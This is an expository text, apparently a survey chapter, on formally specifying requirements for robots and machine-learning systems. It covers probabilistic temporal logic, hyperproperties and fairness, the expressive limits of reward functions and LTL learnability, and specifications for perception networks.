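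Suppose that workers sometimes push a stalled robot, which frees it only 60% of the time and otherwise breaks it. Nobody knows how often they will do this, so the stalled state has two actions and the model becomes a decision process. Under the worst policy, somebody pushes at every stall. The risk per minute rises to 0.0002, the probability of a shift without a breakdown falls to about 0.91, and the formula fails. It fails even if the workers never push the robot, because the model allows them to push it every time.

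A robot that meets the availability formula will rarely have a shift with 99.9% availability. In the original chain, about 79% of shifts (0.9995^480) pass without a stall and so have 100% availability. One lost minute is 0.2% of a shift, so every other shift has 99.8% or less. For a fixed period, an operator can use another formula from the PRISM manual, which gives the expected fraction of time that a system is available between time 0 and time t.

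The time needed to check a PCTL requirement grows polynomially with the number of states in the model, but realistic models can have very many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions a verification of the Bluetooth protocol that used models with more than 10 billion states. The result also depends on probabilities in the model, such as 0.0005, which engineers usually have to estimate from samples.

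### How small failure rates add up

Suppose each delivery fails with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. The probability that 1,000 deliveries all succeed is 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To bring that chance down to 1%, the operator would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

The chance of at least one failure over many deliveries depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If one robot in a thousand has a defect that ruins all its deliveries, and the others never fail, a randomly chosen robot has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given delivery and also a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 deliveries.

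For the same reason, the position of the probability in a formula can change its meaning completely. Consider these two versions of a requirement that parcels arrive within 15 steps:

P≥1 [G (load → P≥0.999 [F≤15 deliver])]

P≥0.999 [G (load → F≤15 deliver)]

The upper formula requires each delivery to have a 99.9% chance of being on time, while the lower one requires a 99.9% chance that every delivery is on time. A robot with an independent 0.1% risk of lateness per delivery satisfies the upper formula, but its chance of never being late is 37% over 1,000 deliveries and zero over an endless run. The English sentence "with 99.9% probability, every parcel arrives on time" could mean either formula.

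### Probabilities in structured English

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, faced this choice when they added probabilities to FRET, NASA's tool for structured English. They considered putting the probability at the start of the sentence, where it would cover the whole requirement. But then "if A, then B" could hold with high probability merely because A rarely happens. They put it just before the timing instead, so that it covers only what must follow the condition. One of their requirements for an aircraft's runway detector reads, lightly simplified:

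"Whenever incursion, the detector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected."

FRET translates this into P≥1 [G (incursion → P>0.9999 [F≤10 incursionDetected])]. The word "whenever" is also new. Unlike the older "when", it makes the obligation apply at every step where the condition is true.

Mavridou and colleagues could express in FRET 313 (85%) of 370 requirements from the research literature and a public benchmark, and all 21 from an aerospace company. Most of the failures involved timing that FRET does not support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". The 85% applies only to requirements that PCTL* can express, because the collection left out long-run probabilities and rewards. It would therefore have excluded the warehouse operator's availability requirement.

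To test the translation, they generated over 7,000 random Markov chains and compared PRISM's result for each formula with a separate calculation of the right answer. This exposed an error in their own formulas that was easy to miss by eye. Such tests cannot detect whether the engineer entered the wrong number. In one of the published examples, the English requirement specifies a probability "greater than 0.99%", presumably a mistake for 99.99%, since the formula has 0.9999.

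### Non-interference

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements such as "leaks no private data". A condition on single runs is a set of runs, and an agent satisfies it if all its runs belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of runs, and an agent satisfies it if the whole set Runs(A, E) is one of them. A hyperproperty can therefore accept a set of runs but reject a subset of it, whereas an agent that satisfies a condition on single runs still satisfies it after some of its runs are removed. In their example, a system nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the requirement because its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer changes the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it violates the requirement, although all its remaining runs were possible before.

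The standard hyperproperty for secrecy is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL with variables for whole runs, can express it. A simple version in *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) amounts to

∀π ∀π′: G (in_π = in_π′) → G (out_π = out_π′),

where *in* stands for the public inputs and *out* for the public outputs. Any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. The formula doesn't mention the secret inputs, so they may differ in any way.

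No condition on single runs is equivalent to non-interference. Suppose that, for systems with one secret input bit h and one public output bit o, there were a set P of runs such that a system is non-interfering exactly when all its runs are in P.

1. A system that always outputs 0 is non-interfering, so its runs (h=0, o=0) and (h=1, o=0) are in P.
2. A system that always outputs 1 is also non-interfering, so (h=0, o=1) and (h=1, o=1) are in P.
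3. A system that outputs h has only the runs (h=0, o=0) and (h=1, o=1). Both are in P, so this system should be non-interfering too. But it publishes the secret, which is a contradiction.

Non-interference is often too strict. For example, a login screen that rejects a wrong password violates it, because the public output depends on a secret. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, notes that HyperLTL can also express declassification, which permits specified releases of secret information. The formula above also fails for any language model that samples its words at random, because the model can give different answers to the same question even if it has no secrets.

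Generalised non-interference allows for such variation. It requires that for any two runs π and π′, there is a third run with the secret inputs of π and the public inputs and outputs of π′. The public inputs and outputs are then compatible with every possible secret. This is a weak guarantee, because some secrets may still be much more likely than others. Suppose a system outputs the secret bit with 99% probability and the opposite bit otherwise. Both outputs are possible for either secret, so the system meets the requirement, but an observer who initially considered both secrets equally likely can be 99% sure of the secret after seeing the output.

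To exclude this, the output probabilities themselves must match. *HyperPCTL* (2018) extends PCTL so that a formula can compare probabilities from several starting states, and gives an algorithm for checking such formulas on Markov chains. Markov decision processes are harder because the formula must also range over policies. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) shows that no algorithm can decide all such formulas, but that one can if policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) shows a similar limit for a different logic and gives methods for part of that logic.

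### Individual fairness

Checking a claim of unequal treatment also requires comparing runs, since each person's case is a separate run. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In their definition, the distance between two people's treatments may be no greater than the distance between the people, measured on a scale suited to the task.

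Work on neural networks often uses a yes-or-no version. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a network f approves person x if f(x) ≥ 0 and otherwise refuses. Another person x′ counts as similar if each non-sensitive attribute j differs by at most a tolerance ε_j, whatever the sensitive attributes are. The network discriminates at x if it gives some similar person the opposite decision. (Local robustness, which requires that small changes to an image leave its label unchanged, has the same form.)

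If all the tolerances are zero, this is non-interference again. The sensitive attributes are the secret inputs, the other attributes are the public inputs, and the decision is the public output.

Positive tolerances cause a problem if the condition must hold for everyone. Suppose software assigns lifting shifts, and people whose lifting capacities differ by up to 5 kg count as similar. Then someone who can lift 20 kg must get the same decision as someone who can lift 25 kg, who must get the same decision as someone who can lift 30 kg, and so on, so the software must approve everyone or refuse everyone. One solution is to require fairness only around selected people. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls this local individual fairness, as opposed to global fairness over the whole input space. Dwork and colleagues' version instead avoids the problem by letting the treatment (such as the probability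 of approval) change gradually.

A network can also satisfy the condition while using a substitute for the sensitive attribute. If postcode counts as non-sensitive but closely tracks ethnic origin, the network can refuse everyone in a district, because the formula only compares people whose non-sensitive attributes have the same or nearby values. Criteria that compare approval rates between groups can detect this, but some of them conflict with each other.

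### Running two copies side by side

Non-interference compares two runs of a system, so it can be written as a condition on single runs of two copies of the system run together. An engineer duplicates the program, renames the variables in the second copy, feeds both copies the same public inputs and leaves their secret inputs free. The condition is then G (out = out′), an ordinary safety property that existing tools can check. Clarkson and Schneider proved that k copies are enough for any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most k finite runs. For example, if a system splits a password into five shares and must never reveal all five across its runs, five copies are enough.

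Checking several copies of a program together is harder because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of copies. A program with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, two copies have about a trillion (10¹²), and five have about 10³⁰. Tools can often, but not always, avoid listing them all.

Generalised non-interference is even harder to check, because for every two runs the checker must find a suitable third one. Finkbeiner reports that each switch between "for all runs" and "there is a run" can add another exponential to the complexity of checking. Most requirements of interest have few such switches.

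PyFair, a tool described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), applies the method to neural networks. It joins two copies of a network, gives both the same non-sensitive inputs but separate sensitive ones, and searches for a pair of people who receive different decisions. If the search covers every path through the joined network without finding such a pair, the network is fair on the inputs covered. If time runs out first, PyFair reports the result as inconclusive.

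A method that needs less computation finds an interval that is certain to contain the network's outputs for everyone similar to a given person. If the whole interval is on one side of the approval threshold, they all get the same decision. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the network may still be fair, because the interval is usually wider than the true range of outputs.

A monitor can check for leaks while the system operates, but it has to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them, which adds up to about 50 million pairs after 10,000 runs. It can detect a violation only if two runs have the same public inputs, and a conversation with a language model may never repeat exactly.

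### Similarity, thresholds and secrets

Finkbeiner concludes that a single specification language for privacy, explainability and fairness "remains out of reach for now". Even where a suitable language exists, people must supply some of the content, such as the list of sensitive attributes and the measure of similarity in a fairness formula. Whether 5 kg of lifting capacity is a small difference depends on the job, and two employers could reasonably disagree.

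The logic also does not determine which thresholds to use. In some safety-critical industries, engineers can look up acceptable probabilities of failure in technical standards, but the warehouse operator has to decide whether 99.9% is worth paying for and whether it applies to each shift or to the average over a year.

The list of secrets is perhaps the easiest part to get wrong, because non-interference protects only the inputs marked secret, even if a public input reveals the same facts. Suppose the engineers mark the staff's medical files as secret but the sick-leave calendar as public. The system can then print the calendar on a noticeboard, including who is off for chemotherapy, and still satisfy non-interference, because any two runs with the same calendar produce the same notice.

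## What a reward function can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce a policy. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The engineer writes a reward function instead of a logical condition, but some requirements that a logical condition can express cannot be expressed by a reward function.

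### Rewards and returns

A Markov reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step of a run, where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. "Markov" means that the number depends on nothing earlier in the run. The discounted return of a run is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return, and the agent looks for a policy with the highest value.

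The robot in the six-cell corridor might get a reward of 10 on arrival, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Arriving on the fifth move then gives a discounted reward of 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 9.6, and arriving ten ticks later gives about 8.7. The discount therefore favours earlier arrival, which the formula F deliver does not.

The obvious substitute for G ¬strike is a reward of −1,000 for striking a person, but the formula prohibits every strike, while the penalty can be outweighed by other rewards. If completing the trip earns 10, a strike ends the trip, and standing still earns nothing, the robot has a higher expected reward from setting off whenever the risk of a strike is below 10/1,010, or just under 1%.

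### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and shows that the hypothesis holds exactly when this preference satisfies five axioms.

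1. Completeness: of any two distributions, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t.

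The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that there is a utility function u over whole histories, and that gambles are ranked by their expected utility. The change in u at each step is already a kind of reward, but it may depend on everything that happened before.

The fifth axiom removes the dependence. Write t·h for the history h with step t in front, and give the empty history a utility of 0. Comparing h with the empty history, the axiom becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h). If r(t) stands for u(t), then

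u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the discounted return written one step at a time. Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference has this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms, and they formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. Their discount may vary from step to step, which is more permissive than the usual constant γ.

The axioms exclude some goals that people hold. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, accepting the hypothesis means giving up incomparable or incommensurable goals. Suppose the warehouse operator prefers a delivery to a parked robot, and a parked robot to a death. The continuity axiom then requires some nonzero probability of death at which sending the robot out is exactly as good as leaving it parked. If the operator rejects every such probability, no reward function can express their goal.

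### A two-state task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer who can convey a task to a learning agent only through a reward. They define three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, have the highest value. It captures a ranking if the policies' values, or the runs' returns, come out in the same order.

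For each kind, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions. In the warehouse, this could be a robot that shuttles between bays A and B and shows a red or a green lamp at each. The colours must differ so that staff can tell the bays apart, but the operator does not mind which bay gets which colour.

Let a_r and a_g be the rewards for red and green at bay A, and b_r and b_g those at bay B. The robot starts at A and alternates, so showing red at A and green at B has the return

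a_r + γb_g + γ²a_r + γ³b_g + … = (a_r + γb_g) / (1 − γ²).

The other returns have the same denominator, so only the numerators matter.

| Lamp at A | Lamp at B | Acceptable? | Numerator of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | a_r + γb_g |
| Green | Red | Yes | a_g + γb_r |
| Red | Red | No | a_r + γb_r |
| Green | Green | No | a_g + γb_g |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a_r + a_g + γ(b_r + b_g), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards works, whatever the discount. The same addition shows that no choice of rewards produces the corresponding ranking of two-step runs.

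The task violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom. Red at bay B is better than green if the robot has just shown green at A, and worse if it has just shown red. Adding a step to the start of the history reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do.

The engineer could still get acceptable behaviour by giving a reward of 1 for red at A and for green at B, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is then acceptable, but the opposite assignment, which the operator likes just as much, gets the lowest value of the four policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. They still judge a reward by how it ranks all the policies, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward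 must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. For a given finite environment, a linear program can find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. But Alice has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

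### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

The warehouse operator might want to reach a certain level of safety first and then maximise deliveries. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards does.

A weighted sum of safety and deliveries cannot reproduce the operator's rule. The rule ranks policies that reach the safety level by deliveries alone, and policies that fall short by safety alone. The first ranking requires safety to have a weight of zero, and the second requires the same of deliveries. Skalse and Abate show that, apart from degenerate cases, a weighted sum also cannot rank policies by their worst-scoring objective, by the number of targets they reach, or by strict priority among objectives.

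*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards, kept separate, can together characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the lamp task, one reward could count green lamps and another red lamps, with a small positive minimum required for each.

Bowling and colleagues reply that goals with constraints break the axioms of rational preference. Suppose an operator wants as many deliveries as possible with a daily accident risk of at most 1%. Plan A makes 10 deliveries at a risk of 0.5%, and plan B makes 20 at 1.5%, so the operator prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot works at all. Plan A then averages 5 deliveries at a risk of 0.25%, and plan B averages 10 at 0.75%. Both are within the limit, so the operator prefers B. Adding the same chance of an idle day to both plans has reversed the preference, which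 violates the independence axiom. The reversal is odd, but legal limits on risk commonly have this form, and a company must comply with them even if they violate an axiom. Engineers can use learning algorithms designed for constraints.

Attitudes to risk are similarly hard to express with a reward function. Someone may prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that the transformed total cannot in general be the return of another Markov reward, because the only transformations that work are changes of scale and zero point. Bowling and colleagues give a case in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the agent dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite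 of what it received, so it has to remember the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves this case.

Skalse and Abate's third class is "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent *could have* done. Their example is the instruction always to be able to return to the start state. If a robot never goes back, whether it complied can depend on whether a door behind it would have opened, and its run can look the same either way. They prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks. An engineer with a complete map of one warehouse could find and penalise the states with no way back, but that list of states would be wrong for the next warehouse.

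### Comparing rewards with logic

A reward machine supplies some of the missing memory. It is a finite automaton that reads the run step by step, and its current state determines which reward function applies. For the lamps, the automaton stores the last colour, and the reward is 1 whenever the robot shows the other colour. Both acceptable policies then receive 1 at every step after the first, and the other two policies receive 0. To train the robot, the engineer adds the automaton's state to the environment's state, which makes the reward Markov again.

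Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines and LTL, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Considering only policies that depend on the current state alone, they determined for all 289 ordered pairs whether the first formalism is at least as expressive as the second. The warehouse examples below illustrate some of the differences.

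| Formalism | A ranking it can express | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Three fixed routes, from shortest to longest | Different lamps at the two bays |
| Discounted reward machine | Different lamps at the two bays | The chance of ever arriving, however late |
| LTL | The chance of ever arriving, however late | Three fixed routes in strict order, with no randomness |
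| Long-run average reward | The share of time the robot is available | Arriving after 5 ticks rather than 15, if the robot then parks for good |

LTL cannot rank the three routes because, without randomness, each route satisfies a formula with probability 0 or 1, which leaves only two grades.

Some formulas rank policies in a way that no discounted reward can. Suppose a robot moves towards its goal with probability p at each tick and otherwise waits. It eventually arrives with probability 1 if p is positive, however small, and with probability 0 if p is zero, so the formula F arrive ranks all positive values of p equally and puts zero below them. A discounted value changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, so it cannot be constant for all positive p and then drop at zero. The same limit applies to reward machines.

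One can also apply a function to the *expected* return, for example by assigning 1 to every policy that succeeds with at least 99.9% probability and 0 to the rest. Like the PCTL formulas for reliability, this sets a threshold and gives no credit for exceeding it. Averaging the scores of individual runs cannot do this, because any score that favours success gives a higher average to a policy that succeeds more often. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on how the policy distributes its actions, so it can favour a robot that varies its behaviour.

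Subramani and colleagues found that five practical formalisms (reward machines, LTL, long-run averages, functions of the expected return and regularised rewards) can each express some ranking that the other four cannot. More general formalisms cover all five, but the researchers suspect that none of these is tractable to optimise in general. One of these general formalisms needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or four million rewards for 1,000 states and four actions. The researchers did not study tractability, so their comparison doesn't establish which formalism an engineer should use.

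### The price of logic

LTL objectives have a serious disadvantage when an agent has to learn from experience. A common standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. This must hold in every environment, and the number of sampled steps may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms that meet this standard exist for discounted rewards.

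*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if, for some fixed number N, the first N steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. F≤15 arrive is therefore learnable, but F arrive and G ¬strike are not. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves that reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states are not learnable objectives.

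The proof uses a pair of environments that differ only in what two actions do in the starting state g. The goal is to reach state h at some point. An agent that enters state h or state q stays there permanently.

| Action in g | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | To q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | To h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

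1. Always choosing the right action reaches h with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one never does.
2. Until the agent has seen a move out of g, its experience is the same in both environments. Whatever policy it then returns, its chance of being nearly optimal is at most one half in at least one of them. Mixing the two actions equally does not help, since it reaches h only half the time.
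3. The probability of seeing no such move in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N.
4. The algorithm therefore fails in one of the environments with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it needs N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples.

For δ = 5%, the bound is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no finite number of samples is enough for all environments, even though each has only three states and two actions. The same argument works for G ¬q. Yang and colleagues extend it to every other formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps, because for each one, a run can repeat some pattern for any length of time before the verdict changes. They also tested several existing algorithms and found that the number of samples needed for 90% success rose steeply as p fell.

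Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they give little weight to distant events. With a reward of 1 for reaching h, γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, the best policy is worth about 0.0001. A policy that never reaches h is within 0.01 of the best, so with that tolerance the algorithm can meet its guarantee without learning anything useful.

Engineers cannot safely translate "eventually arrive" into a discounted reward when they do not know the transition probabilities. Suppose one route gets the robot to its goal immediately with probability 90% and otherwise never, while a second has a 1% chance of getting it there at each tick and so always succeeds eventually. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for arriving, the first route has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 and the second about 0.5, so a robot maximizing this reward takes the first route, which fails 10% of the time. A discount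 factor closer to 1 fixes this case, but the problem returns if the safe route is slower. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine avoids the problem for all transition probabilities. Reward machines with long-run averages preserve the best policies for reaching a goal or avoiding unsafe states, but average rewards have no PAC guarantee without further assumptions.

### Ways around the limit

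The simplest remedy is a deadline, which makes a formula learnable and also lets a monitor detect violations. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general condition, which is roughly that an objective's value can be computed to any chosen precision from a long enough opening part of the run. Discounted returns satisfy this condition, but F arrive does not.

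Other researchers keep the formula but train on a discounted approximation, which approaches the original as its parameters approach a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such approximations are learnable at any fixed setting of these parameters. Choosing the setting is difficult because a discount that works for one value of p fails for a smaller value.

In the Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticises earlier methods of this kind for leaving that choice unclear and for needing too many samples. Shao's algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, combines it with the environment and builds a reward for the combination. It comes with a proof of optimality and needs fewer samples than existing methods. Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a bound on the number of samples that holds in every environment, so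 the proof cannot include one.

The same applies to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). Any such guarantee has to depend on something about the environment besides its size. In the pair above, a map of the possible transitions would be enough to identify the right action without any samples, but not if both actions could lead to either state and only the odds differed. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues showed in 2014 that a lower bound on the transition probabilities is enough for the guarantee. The agent cannot get this bound from its samples, because a transition rarer than the bound would probably not appear in them, so the engineer has to supply it as a domain assumption.

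## Requirements about things that no sensor reading defines

The formulas so far have used propositions such as *strike* and *person_ahead* as if their truth values were known. A camera supplies only numbers, and a program has to work out from them whether a person is ahead. Engineers usually train a neural network to do this, and they then need a standard to check the network against.

### An emergency brake with a camera

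Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, uses the example of a car's automatic emergency brake. A neural network detects objects in the camera image, and a controller brakes when an obstacle is near. Over positions, the requirement to brake for pedestrians is easy to write. If d is the distance to the nearest pedestrian ahead and b(v) is the braking distance at speed v, it could be

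G (d < b(v) + 2 → brake),

with a margin of two metres. But the network does not receive d. It receives an image, and an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 1.8 million numbers. Nobody knows a formula over those numbers that is true exactly when they show a pedestrian. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, therefore ask what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

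There is an argument that it cannot have one:

1. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody could define "pedestrian" over pixels.
2. Verifying that the network is correct requires a definition that does not come from the network itself.
3. By the first premise, there is no such definition, so nobody can verify that the network is correct.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) state the first premise for stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that if someone could define all possible stop signs in terms of pixels, machine learning would be unnecessary, because a programmer could build the detector from the definition. The argument is plausible for stop signs but not for learned components in general. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives examples of networks that should compute a maximum or sort a list, two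 tasks that have exact definitions.

A definition also doesn't always yield a usable program. Given an exact model of light and cameras, one could define a pedestrian image as any image that some street scene with a visible pedestrian would produce. A detector that applied this definition directly would have to search through all possible street scenes. But to check an existing detector, one can start from the scenes and test whether it gives the right answer for each. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes doing this with the simulators that companies already use for training and testing. Its specifications cover every case that the simulator could generate.

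The second premise is true of complete correctness, but a network can fail a check that doesn't require a full definition. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) says a complete specification is unattainable and recommends partial ones, which state conditions that any correct network must meet. People can also label whether individual images show a pedestrian without being able to define one, though they can label only finitely many.

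The pixels do not always determine the answer, so the argument understates the problem in one respect. A life-size photograph on the back of a van can produce the same image as a real person. A real pedestrian can also be missing from the image. In *Patronus* (2026), the driving system's planner received exact positions from a simulator for everything within 60 metres, including pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks. No camera network could match that, however well trained. A requirement on the network therefore has to be limited to visible pedestrians, and the car needs a separate rule for driving past parked trucks.

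### Local robustness

The most common partial specification avoids the concept altogether. Local robustness requires that small changes to a given image x* leave the network's output f unchanged:

for every image x: d(x*, x) ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x*).

Here d is a distance between images, often the largest change in any pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, no pixel may change by more than one hundredth of the range. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) links the popularity of such properties to the fact that they do not require characterising the set of relevant images.

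Proving local robustness can take a lot of computation for large networks. The proof is also little evidence that a network detects pedestrians, because a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The formula leaves out many harmless changes, such as the rotations mentioned in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Even moving an image sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of a coat white, which is the largest change a pixel can undergo.

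A change that matters can also fall within a small distance. At dusk, a distant pedestrian in a grey coat may differ from the road behind by less than 0.01 in every pixel, and the formula then requires the same answer with and without the pedestrian.

Engineers also cannot require robustness around every possible image, because small steps add up, as they do with the lifting shifts. An image of an empty road can fade into one of a pedestrian in a hundred steps of 0.01, so the network would have to give both the same answer.

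Seshia suggests measuring the change in the scene instead of the image. Let s and s′ be descriptions of scenes and R a renderer, a program that turns a description into an image. Semantic robustness is then

s ≈ s′ ∧ x = R(s) ∧ x′ = R(s′) → f(x) ≈ f(x′).

Two scenes might count as similar if the pedestrian stands ten centimetres further left or the sun is slightly lower. This definition allows large pixel changes but excludes those that no similar scene could cause. However, it needs a realistic renderer, and a network that never detects anyone would still meet a requirement based on it.

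### Metamorphic relations

Software testers faced a similar problem long before neural networks. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which lack an oracle, meaning a practical way to determine the correct output for a given input. One example is a program written to find an answer nobody knows, because there is no known answer to check its output against.

In 1998 Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

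f(T(x)) = U(f(x)),

where T is a known change to the input and U is the change it must cause in the output. Suppose a detector outputs the pedestrian's horizontal position u, from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right. If T mirrors the image, the new output must be 1 − u. Sometimes the output must not change at all. For example, a laser scanner may list the points it has measured in any order, and reordering the list should not affect whether the detector finds a person.

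Like non-interference, these relations compare two runs, so a tool can check them on two copies of the network. If a relation fails, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the failure does not show which. Both outputs may be wrong even when the relation holds, as with a detector that passes the mirror test because it always puts the pedestrian in the middle of the image.

The tester must also get the relation right. A mirrored "no left turn" sign forbids right turns, so a network that reads signs should change its answer. For fog, frost or darkness, the amount determines whether the answer should stay the same. A little frost on the lens should make no difference, but enough of it hides the pedestrian completely, and the relation does not specify the limit.

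### Human performance as the limit

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, argue that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions about it, the change should not affect the network's decisions either. They find the limit of such changes by experiment.

They first define a measure of visual change that applies to frost as well as blur. The measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing image-quality score that equals 1 for an image as good as the original. Values of the measure near 1 therefore mean severe degradation.

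About 2,000 people then took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. Five people judged each image, giving 80,000 judgements in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same image. The researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and found where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, accuracy dropped at a visual change of 0.84, and agreement with the answers for the original images dropped at 0.91.

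These thresholds give two requirements for a network:

- Correctness-preservation: its accuracy on images with frost up to 0.84 must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction-preservation: with frost up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers at least as often as it does with minimal frost.

The second requirement needs no labels, because it only compares the network's outputs before and after the change. The two requirements can give different results, because a network may be about as accurate after the change but make its mistakes on different images.

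Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. However, the test was very strict for the higher-resolution photographs. ResNet50, a well-known network, classified 99.53% of the originals correctly and 99.08% of the images with added noise, a gap of 0.45 percentage points. It could pass only if the gap plus 1.645 times the gap's standard deviation of 0.61 points was zero or less. With that standard deviation, it would have had to be a full point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100%. The results for small, low-resolution images are more worrying, with gaps of up to 8 points.

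A consistently bad network can also satisfy correctness-preservation. In the researchers' example, a network meets the requirement if it classifies a third of the images correctly both before and after a change in brightness. Because the requirement concerns averages, it guarantees nothing about any particular pedestrian.

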